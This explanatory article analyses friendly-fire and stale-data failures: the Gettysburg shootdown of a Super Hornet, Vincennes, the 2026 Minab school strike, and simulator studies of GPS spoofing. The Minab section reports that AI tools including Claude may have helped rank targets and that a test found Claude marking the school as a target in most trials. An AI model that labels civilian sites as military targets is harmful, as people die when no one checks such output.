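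Most of the times below come from *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the investigation. The return of Link 16, the signs of friendly fire and the wait for an order come from Air Force Times. All times are Zulu (UTC), three hours behind local time in the Red Sea.

| Time (Zulu) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off to defend the group, with working Link 16 |
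| 17:11 | An E-2D Hawkeye early-warning aircraft takes off |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons; the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft have landed |
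| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 | Gettysburg announces an engagement and fires the first missile |
| About 23:25 | Gettysburg fires the second missile; the carrier's staff see signs of friendly fire |
| Almost 23:30 | The staff have still not ordered a cease-fire |

The accounts give inconsistent times. A shootdown at 23:25 Zulu would be 02:25 local time, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts it shortly before 2 a.m., and a retired captain whose account appears below puts it at about 3 a.m. Shukla also lists two ships each firing at an incoming missile at 21:09, but after the landings at 21:51. If the correct time was 22:09, the gap between the last real cruise missiles and the jets was about an hour and a quarter, not two and a quarter.

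Based on the timing in Air Force Times, Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired. If so, the three-hour outage alone can't explain the missing labels. But investigators quoted by TWZ found that the ship had lost Link 16 numerous times in the days and hours before the shootdown, so the link may have dropped out again.

### How the jets lost their friendly label

A computer can keep an aircraft labeled friendly as long as it holds the track. If the radar loses the aircraft and finds it again, the computer may open a new track with a new number and no history, and someone then has to identify the aircraft again.

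A cruiser like Gettysburg shuts down a large part of its main radar when a helicopter takes off or lands, because the beam can harm the helicopter. On the night Gettysburg mistook friendly jets for missiles, its helicopter was coming back, and according to TWZ the radar coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the ship fired.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of Gettysburg's type, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that at least one operator had received a valid friendly response from the Super Hornet. The ship then reduced its radar, he writes, and when the radar detected the jet again, the watch labelled it a "vampire", the code word for an incoming hostile missile. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote about nine months before the Navy released its investigation. The official findings supported much of his account, including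 the reduced radar, but the published extracts don't confirm the friendly response.

A second radar could have covered the gap, but the one on the E-2D flying overhead was also having problems. Gettysburg also had the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network in which ships and aircraft pool their radar measurements to build one track. With CEC, a ship can keep following an aircraft that its own radar has lost, provided that another member of the network still detects it. Eyer writes that CEC was not working on Gettysburg that night and would otherwise have ruled out the mistake. The second claim seems too strong, because CEC would have depended partly on the E-2D's faulty radar.

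IFF should have restored the label as soon as the radar found the jets again. US forces use an encrypted version called Mode 5, which only friendly equipment can answer. Mode 5 had been failing in several ways on Gettysburg, according to the investigation, as quoted by TWZ. The display sometimes showed no Mode 5 answers and sometimes showed stale ones. A jet flying at 300 knots covers about 3 km in 20 seconds, so a 20-second-old answer appears well behind the aircraft, and the computer may not match it to the radar track. The IFF answers also failed to correlate with the tracks from CEC, so the ship could receive a valid answer and still leave the radar track without a label.

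Link 16 offered another way to identify the jets. A jet reports its own position in precise participant location and identification (PPLI) messages, which put a friendly symbol on other members' displays. If those messages stop, a ship's radar can still track the jet, but only as an unknown.

It isn't clear where the jets' messages were lost. Eyer mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but also says that the cruiser's software was holding up PPLI messages. The second explanation looks more likely because the investigators listed a PPLI problem among Gettysburg's defects, and someone on the carrier's staff saw friendly symbols at 23:25, although these may have come from another source.

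### When a missing answer counts as a threat

A missing IFF reply is normally weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. It mattered much more on 22 December because, as Eyer explains, the group was under an air warning that required its ships to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, a failure in the identification equipment makes friendly aircraft appear hostile.

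How much a missing answer proves depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer:

odds of a missile after no answer = odds before × (chance that a missile gives no answer ÷ chance that a friend gives no answer)

Nobody has published the share of friendly answers that Gettysburg missed, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a watch team starts with a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that an approaching contact is a missile, which never gives a valid answer. If the ship's equipment misses only 2 per cent of friendly answers, a missing answer multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the chance of a missile to about 72 per cent. If the equipment misses half of them, a missing answer only doubles the odds, and the chance is about 10 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator needs to know the condition of the equipment before interpreting a missing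 answer.

The missing Link 16 message added almost nothing to the evidence from the missing IFF answer if, as Eyer says, the same part of the ship's software was delaying IFF answers, PPLI messages and electronic warfare reports. If two independent systems each missed 2 per cent of friends, the absence of a signal from both would multiply the odds that a contact was not a friend by 2,500.

The ship also had an automatic safeguard. According to Eyer, the missile system sends an IFF challenge before every shot and will not fire at an aircraft that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. This protects a friendly aircraft from a mistaken order to fire, but only if the ship receives the reply. When a ship's IFF is failing, the safeguard stops working and the crew is also most likely to misidentify an aircraft.

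Even without IFF or Link 16, the jets' height and speed were reasons to hesitate before firing. The leading Super Hornet was flying at about 300 knots and passing through 2,000 feet on its way to the carrier. The second was 5 nautical miles behind at 5,000 feet. An anti-ship cruise missile usually flies faster and much closer to the water. Investigators referred to "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). However, the radar had only recently returned to full coverage, so the watch may have had little time to study the tracks.

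Shukla compares the shootdown with one in March 2003, when a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery had classified the aircraft as a missile homing on its radar, and the US board thought the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. British investigators concluded that the Patriot crew lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture. Shukla judges that a deliberate pause could have let the crew identify the aircraft correctly, particularly as nobody expected that kind of missile in the area. Gettysburg was part of a far better network, but its crew did not know how badly the network was working.

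### Faults that nobody passed on

The watch officer's log on Gettysburg showed an average of eleven Mode 5 IFF failures a day during the week before the shootdown, according to Shukla. Five more occurred in the final five hours before it, about twice the earlier rate. The crew reset the equipment each time and did not report the failures to the strike group, whose staff did not know that the ship's IFF was unreliable. The group's standing orders required every US ship to have fully working IFF.

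A Navy definition that Shukla quotes may help explain the lack of reports. Under it, a malfunction is a "casualty" only if it affects the ship's main mission and the crew can't expect to correct it within 48 hours. A fault that disappears after a reset might never qualify, even if it returns every hour, so a reporting system designed for lasting failures can easily miss it. The log still listed these failures as casualties, so the crew did not treat them as trivial.

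The combat information centre, where the crew manages the air picture and the weapons, was changing its watch as the jets returned, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, The Washington Times reports. When the jets appeared as unknown, they had no particular reason to blame the equipment. Investigators found an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly, according to Air Force Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that people up and down the chain of command relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology and failed to voice concerns.

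The operators could have tested the equipment against two aircraft they already knew to be friendly, the E-2D overhead and the ship's own helicopter close by. If either had given no valid answer, that would have warned them of a fault, most likely in the ship's receiver or software. One valid answer would not have ruled out an intermittent fault.

The crew also thought that the Navy's jets had already landed, when two patrols of fighters, the tankers and the E-2D were still in the air. This mistake made a missile seem more likely even before anyone considered IFF, because a contact that approaches after the last friendly aircraft has landed is very likely to be hostile. The Super Hornet that Gettysburg destroyed had been refuelling other jets, although some newspapers described it as returning from the strike.

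The misunderstanding began with the planning. Shukla writes that the cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters, the zones where fighters and ships' missiles would both operate, and the ranges at which one would hand targets to the other. People from the carrier's air wing could not remember anyone representing the cruiser at the rehearsal. When the Houthis responded early, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to object. As the aircraft returned, some of the radio messages about them went unacknowledged.

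The ship and the carrier's air wing also had little practice working together. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two. A crew with more experience of the air wing might have known what its tankers looked like on radar at the end of a mission, or which controller to call about an unexplained track.

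According to Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, investigators noted that fatigue might also have affected the crew. Business Insider reports some confusion about whether the Houthi attack had ended.

### Five minutes without a cease-fire order

Gettysburg announced the first engagement by radio at 23:24. The Super Hornet's crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. About 40 seconds after the first launch, Gettysburg fired at the second jet.

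The carrier's staff saw the first sign of trouble at 23:25, according to Air Force Times, when the strike group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, on what the display had shown as an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread among the staff, but the battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the admiral, did not order a cease-fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes.

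The carrier's staff noticed the error about two minutes after 23:23, when the watch began treating the jets as threats. How long the correction took is less certain. Gettysburg fired its last missile at about 23:25, but it also targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing, and no published account gives the time when the watch stopped treating that aircraft as hostile. No order came until nearly 23:30, about seven minutes after the first false identification.

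The second jet's crew had to save themselves by making distress calls, switching on their afterburners and turning. Shukla reports that the missile's motor burned out five seconds before it reached the jet's position. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet, which is consistent with a Super Hornet's length of about 60 feet.

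The group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. This saves time when missiles are approaching, and it works well if the superior is watching closely and has better information. But a subordinate can mistake a confused staff's silence for approval. Gettysburg announced that it was engaging a track, heard no objection and carried on.

Shukla argues that dividing responsibility between two ships made this worse. Gettysburg controlled the missiles, while an officer on the Truman controlled the fighters. The leading jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so people on the Truman knew it was friendly while the cruiser was preparing to shoot at it.

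Several people may have known the jet was friendly before the first launch. Besides the operator who had received a valid IFF reply, Eyer describes another on Gettysburg who recognised the jet from its radar emissions. That operator apparently reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to get the message through. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

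These details support the investigators' conclusion, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. If the staff first realised the mistake at 23:25, forty seconds was very little time to stop it. The finding is more convincing if it rests on what the carrier's controllers already knew about the returning jets.

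Even the helicopter beside the cruiser received no warning. Shukla writes that its pilots were wearing night-vision goggles as they approached the deck when the first launch flooded them with light. The ship waved the helicopter off to the left, but fired again while it was still close.

### The captain's decision and the faulty software

Investigators held Gettysburg's captain responsible. They found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". (TWZ prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable".) They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The captain had poor situational awareness, and his team could not help him restore it.

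The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025. It is unclear whether the Navy dismissed him. The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has refused to say publicly whom it disciplined.

A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the service had found it across the fleet. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and their crews had been using software with several known defects. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the system that links these ships' radars, computers and weapons. The Aviationist describes malfunctions in both the cruiser's IFF and the E-2D's radar, although it also states that no mechanical failure contributed.

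Eyer also claims that the Navy rushed the software to Gettysburg without telling the crew about serious faults. In his account, engineers had known since 2021 that electronic warfare reports could get stuck. If this is true, other people knew the system's weaknesses better than the captain who was relying on it. The published findings support the claim that the software had problems but do not establish that anyone concealed them.

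The software faults are a partial defence of the captain. His crew may not have known why IFF was failing, but the log shows they knew it was failing. If the captain also knew, he should have demanded more evidence before firing. It is less clear that he knew, because the failures were not reported to the strike group and the operators around him had just come on watch. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame when he signed the investigation. According to Air Force Times, he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency.

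The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives. Immediately after the shootdown, the group sharply reduced its flying and adopted more restrictive rules for air defence, according to Shukla. These changes match the effects of friendly fire listed in *Who Goes There*, an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, which include hesitation, excessive supervision and loss of initiative. A crew that becomes too cautious about unknown tracks may let a real missile through.

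It is too early to tell how much the repairs have helped. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that the US military is investigating whether friendly fire brought down an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Officials have not ruled out enemy fire or mechanical failure. One theory is that another US fighter shot it down, in which case the fault would probably lie outside the ships' software. A US official told CNN that near misses had been common over the strait because pilots have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are trying to destroy.

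### USS Vincennes and the reused track number

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation, published that year, found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing. The airliner was also transmitting a civilian IFF code, but one operator reported a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 had just left. Fogarty concluded that the Aegis system had worked as designed and that stress and expectation might have led the crew to distort what they saw. On Gettysburg, by contrast, much of the correct information never reached the display.

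Later analysts proposed another reason for the reports of a descent. Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides had labelled it 4131. When the data link matched the two tracks to one aircraft, it kept 4131. The number 4474 was then reassigned to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. They suggested that when the captain asked what 4474 was doing, someone looked up that number and read out the descent of the wrong aircraft.

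The theory is plausible but disputed. Fogarty did not identify the reused number as the cause, and an operator who mistook the airliner's falling range for its altitude could also have reported a descent. If the theory is right, both tracks were accurate, and better radar would not have helped. The crew would have needed a warning that the number now referred to a different aircraft.

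## The Minab school strike of 2026 and reports of outdated target data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed about 120 children. Unnamed US officials say the military's target database still listed the building as part of a naval base. The military had years to notice the error, far longer than the minutes the crews of Gettysburg and Vincennes had to notice that an identification was wrong. A US military analyst noticed the change in 2019.

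The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. It opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the attack. Centcom received the results in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

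### What happened on 28 February

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a compound of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reconstructs the morning from satellite images, videos and second-hand accounts. The air campaign began at 9.45 local time, and a satellite image from 10.23 shows the school undamaged. The provincial governor said the missiles hit at 10.45, while an Iranian news site quoted by Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, gave the time as 11.20. Staff had started calling parents at about 10, but many children were still waiting for a lift home when the missiles hit.

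Iranian authorities reported 168 dead, a figure Amnesty could not confirm. The judiciary's news agency counted 110 children, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. A journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) asked why so many boys were in a girls' school. The Reuters investigation in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that a boys' school seemed to share the building, which probably explains their presence.

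A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact. It found that a first missile hit the lower floor and a second hit the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile. If the missiles had strayed from a correct target, the strike would not be evidence of an error in the target data. But two missiles are unlikely to have strayed to the same spot, and Amnesty measured 74 metres between the school and the nearest building hit in the compound.

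The mission called the strike a war crime. The White House and State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and the US has never publicly accepted responsibility. Iran calls the attack deliberate. Jeffrey Lewis, an analyst quoted by Michigan Public (2026) four days after the strike, thought an error was more likely and suggested that American planners had not updated their targets.

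Most of the evidence for that explanation comes from anonymous sources. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated targeting data. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials directly involved in the investigation. Many later articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so the number of outlets carrying the story is weak evidence of how many people confirmed it.

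### When the building became a school

Satellite images show when the change happened, so the dating doesn't depend on officials. The outlets examined different images, so their dates vary slightly, but they are consistent with a single sequence of events. The date for the football pitch comes from Human Rights Watch (2026).

| Date | What the evidence shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2013 | The building is inside the base, behind a guarded perimeter | Amnesty International |
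| Mid-2015 | A wall separates it from the rest of the base | The Business Standard |
| 28 October 2016 | Three new gates are visible and two guard posts have gone | Amnesty International |
| By August 2017 | A football pitch is marked out in the courtyard | Human Rights Watch |
| 2018 | Painted murals appear on the outer walls | The Business Standard |
| 1 December 2025 | People are standing outside the school | Amnesty International |

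Amnesty could not determine when the building became a school. The wall alone is not proof of the change, and the pitch is better evidence. If the building was a school by August 2017, a record that called it a military facility had been wrong for at least eight and a half years by the time of the strike. If the building became a school when the wall was built, the record had been wrong for more than ten years.

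One of Amnesty's contacts said the building had once been the compound's command headquarters, so the original entry may well have been correct. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission says the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. A planner who received such a tip and looked up the commander's headquarters in an old database could have chosen the school. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the UN's account with the one from US officials.

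### How a target record ages

A computer eventually drops a radar track when new detections stop. But when someone identifies a building from images or other intelligence and enters its coordinates and function, the entry stays the same until a person changes it.

Centcom's targets came from a system of this kind. The main US database of foreign military sites, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and is often updated by hand. The government's audit office said in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies". The Los Angeles Times reports that MIDB's partly automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that under Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authority for both target and no-strike lists.

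Analysts tend to update records for places where they expect a war. A former senior intelligence official said that some records for Syria were 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. As relations with North Korea worsened from 2017, updating the critical records among several thousand outdated targets there took more than a year, even with new satellite images.

Copying can hide a record's age. For example, an analyst might review an entry in 2021 that is based on a photograph from 2013, and a planner might copy it into a strike list in February 2026. If the list showed only the 2026 date, a judgement based on the 2013 photograph would look a few days old. The 2021 date would also be misleading if the analyst had only checked that the coordinates matched a building. A proper provenance record would show the date of the photograph that someone last used to decide what the building was for. The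 dates shown in the Minab entry are not publicly known.

Old images may be only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. Those images would date from about 2019, when the wall, gates, pitch and murals were already visible from above. If the seven-year figure is right, the label on the record was older than the images, and a careful look at them might have been enough to question it.

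### The warning of 2019

In 2019, an intelligence analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed the changes at the Minab site and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the database that planners use to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. The New York Times reported that the analyst told one other person that the building appeared to be a school.

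By Bloomberg's account, the analyst's remark mostly did not get through, whereas Newsweek's summary mentions "ignored warnings", which suggests that somebody received them and did nothing. At least two systems in which analysts comment on images have historically had no link to the target database, so an analyst could record a correct observation in one of them while the error stayed in the database. The first analyst noticed the change perhaps two years after the pitch appeared, and the correction then failed to reach the people who needed it for another seven years.

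Analysts looked at the same building several more times in the following years without updating the database, which is harder to excuse. They may not have seen the 2019 remark, or may have been checking something else about the site.

The military had one more formal opportunity to check its target data. Before a campaign, a commander can order "target vetting", in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Doctrine makes this optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a war would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the attack. If that process covered the school, it missed a change that outsiders were able to date from satellite images within four days of the strike, although they had the advantage of knowing which building to examine.

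### What Maven did with the record

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is software for planning and running military operations. It combines more than 150 data inputs, including intelligence on possible targets, and presents them to commanders as one picture. It does for targets roughly what a common operational picture does for ships and aircraft, and it can spread an old error in the same way.

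According to the Los Angeles Times, the Minab site entered Maven with its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility and was then among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials do not say whether the software or a person recommended it, but by their account the data was already wrong about the building's use before Maven processed it.

Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Manson and Chang write in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that Claude and other AI tools help Centcom generate "points of interest" and speed up its work. In the Washington Post's account, as relayed by Financial Express' *No company more 'hypocritical' than Anthropic, taunts Elon Musk*, the system had a larger role, suggesting hundreds of targets, supplying their coordinates and ranking them by importance. Such a ranking can make an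 old record more dangerous, because it moves the entry up the list based on what the building supposedly is, without adding evidence that the description is still true.

The officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality.

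Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, but its denial is compatible with the officials' complaint about over-reliance on AI. The software could have worked as the contract required while its users counted on a check it did not perform, with each side assuming the other was looking for old data. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which supports this reading. The function has already found some anomalies, so the Minab record was probably not the only faulty one.

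### A thousand targets in 24 hours

US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The checking was less rushed than this rate suggests, because planners can examine a fixed site weeks before a strike. The time available before the attack matters more. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the period for finalising targets, and that Maven did in several minutes much of the list-building that had once taken staff hours.

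Compiling target lists faster could in principle give people more time to check what each building is for. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed Project Maven, the Pentagon effort behind the software, worries that officers will use the extra time to make more decisions instead of better ones. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target.

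The Pentagon had also cut the staff most likely to ask whether a building had civilians in it. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, its civilian-harm teams shrank by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's went from ten to one. At 15 minutes per target, that one person would have needed 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to review 1,000 targets. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and commanders had chosen to leave the team out of the planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the building.

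### Anthropic's answer

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Stan's (2026) article for The Next Web, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Amodei said the use of Claude did not break Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said it illustrated why it matters that a human makes that decision.

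The principle settles who is responsible for a strike, but it does little to catch an outdated record. An officer who sees only the database's description of a building cannot tell that it is out of date. To catch the error at Minab, the human in charge would have needed a recent image and time to study it, or a call from someone who had read the analyst's remark. By Amodei's account, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model, so it also cannot say whether the model made the error harder or easier to spot.

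Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that long before AI, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer, whether a person or a machine produced it.

### Whether newer images would have been enough

A test in November 2026 suggests that up-to-date photographs alone do not solve the problem. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, gave several models public satellite images of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 that clearly showed the wall, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69 per cent of trials, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Anthropic called the results unacceptable.

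The test was simplified, and it does not show that any of these models had a part in the strike. Vals counted a trial as a failure if the model drew a box that covered the school, so a large box around the whole compound may also have counted. Even so, a building beside a base can look military to a viewer who has been told to find targets, because the request leads the viewer to expect them.

Public information would have been more useful at Minab. The school had a website, and a local business directory showed a photograph of its alley with a sign reading "Girls School". Both were good checks because they didn't depend on the military's database. Targeting specialists have proposed automatically comparing target data with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person for review. The Pentagon announced an AI project along these lines in June. Such a comparison should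 work well for places with an online presence, but a village clinic with no website would produce no conflict, and a hurried planner might take that as confirmation that the target was military.

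## Simulator experiments on how well people notice false data

A real incident involves one crew, so it cannot show how often other crews would have caught the same error. In a simulator, researchers can give many people the same false data and know exactly when it began. Most participants have been pilots or vehicle operators working alone. Some experiments also included an automatic detector, but the researchers scripted its alerts, so the results are evidence about people, not about how well current AI finds false data.

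### When an alert tells people where to look

At Duke University, 36 people, most of them in their twenties, supervised simulated drones on two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. A map showed where GPS placed each drone, and a camera view showed the ground it was really flying over. The participants sent the drones to targets, steered them around hazards and counted road junctions in the camera view. Occasionally, a message warned that someone might be spoofing a drone. Participants then compared the camera view with the map and decided whether to override the drone and send it home.

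In results published in 2018, participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false alarms. Each person received 15 alerts, 7 of them false, so someone who believed every alert would have been right 53 per cent of the time. The participants were right about 81 per cent of the time after only a short practice session. Even so, 12 of the 36 lost at least one drone to an attack.

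Supervising six drones instead of three did not measurably reduce accuracy, although the drones suffered more than three times as much damage from hazards. The alert may have kept the checking accurate by directing attention to the right drone, while the steering got worse.

Participants who took longer to decide were right less often. The correlation was −0.375, so decision time accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Ambiguous ground takes longer to judge and is easier to misjudge, and the experiment did not vary the time allowed, so the correlation does not show that deciding faster improves accuracy.

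The choice of landmark may have made a small difference to accuracy. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, counted 641 comparisons between camera and map. Participants who compared road patterns were wrong 15 per cent of the time, against about 20 per cent for those who used terrain or buildings. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, found two main ways of checking and no significant difference in accuracy between them.

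A comparison also works only where the true location and the false one look different, so even a careful operator would learn little from a check over uniform farmland. Elfar and colleagues therefore designed software that routes a drone over distinctive ground and tells the operator when to check.

The alert always came 10 to 20 seconds after an attack began, so the experiment measured how well people judge a suspected error, not how soon they notice one unaided. The attacks were also crude, turning the drone by 30 to 60 degrees, whereas the captain of the White Rose of Drachs went off course with steering corrections of less than 4 degrees. Elfar and colleagues point out that an attacker who adds small deviations gradually can escape automatic detection, and then no alert would prompt the operator to look.

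### Noticing a problem and explaining it

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested pilots without the alert. Thirty student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University flew a simulated Cessna 172 on three flights. On the first, false distances and headings led them towards the wrong airport in Fort Myers, Florida. On the second, false data led them towards the wrong one of two parallel runways at Tampa, in weather too poor for them to check the runway by eye. On the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

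The pilots responded after 46.7 seconds on average. Beginners took 52.3 seconds, pilots with a private licence 46.9, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating 42.0.

The average times fall with experience, but the published test of that difference appears to be a mistake. The paper reports an F value (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) of 221.90, against a threshold of 7.71. Comparing the group labels 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times produces exactly these two numbers, but that comparison doesn't test whether the pilots differ. The paper does not give the spread of individual times, so the ten-second gap between beginners and advanced pilots could be due to chance. A separate test found a link between experience and how well the pilots handled the flights.

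All the participants seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. On two of the flights that was a sensible guess, because the researchers had falsified the airspeed, which a real Cessna measures from air pressure, not GPS. Durieux and colleagues also report signs of confirmation bias at every level of experience. However, a single analyst judged from the pilots' behaviour whether they showed bias, and the researchers describe these judgements as unvalidated.

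The simulator had another limit that probably shortened the response times. The researchers could not falsify the moving map on the second screen, so it kept showing the aircraft's true position. In a real attack, the same false GPS signal would normally corrupt that map too. But the experiment also had no air traffic controllers or automatic alarms, either of which might have helped the pilots respond sooner.

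Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, use an earlier model of deception to explain why people can notice a problem but misdiagnose it. In the model, a person sees something that contradicts an expectation, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one and reaches an overall judgement. Someone can see the mismatch at once and still reach the wrong answer if they never think of deception. For example, a pilot who blames a broken speed indicator stops trusting the speed, but the harm comes later if the pilot still trusts a position from the same corrupted source.

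Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) show in *A View from the Cockpit* how much noticing false data can depend on when an independent check becomes available. They recruited 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 and, in one scenario, falsified the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The false beam led to a point about 2 km too far along the runway and kept the aircraft 107 metres too high, and no alarm sounded.

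Four pilots saw the problem and landed by eye. The other 26 abandoned the landing at an average height of 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed normal until they could see the lights beside the runway, which show by their colour whether an aircraft is too high or too low. In thick fog, they would have seen those lights much later or not at all.

The pilots then disagreed about what was wrong. Eight decided that only the vertical guidance was false and kept using the sideways guidance from the same landing system. Eleven abandoned the system and used satellite navigation or instructions from a controller's radar. All of them landed safely because they had a working alternative and didn't need to know exactly what had failed.

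### Obeying an alarm that nobody believes

Smith and colleagues also sent up to ten false aircraft towards each of the same 30 pilots during a flight of about half an hour. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, orders the pilot to climb or descend. Pilots must obey within seconds.

Most pilots recognised that the traffic was false. The intruders moved strangely, air traffic control could not see them, and some pilots said they normally received at most one such order a year. Yet all but one obeyed every order while the system was on its full setting. On average they followed 4.5 orders before turning it down. By the end, 15 pilots had set it to announce traffic without giving orders, 11 had switched it off, and 4 had left it fully on. Two returned to their departure airport.

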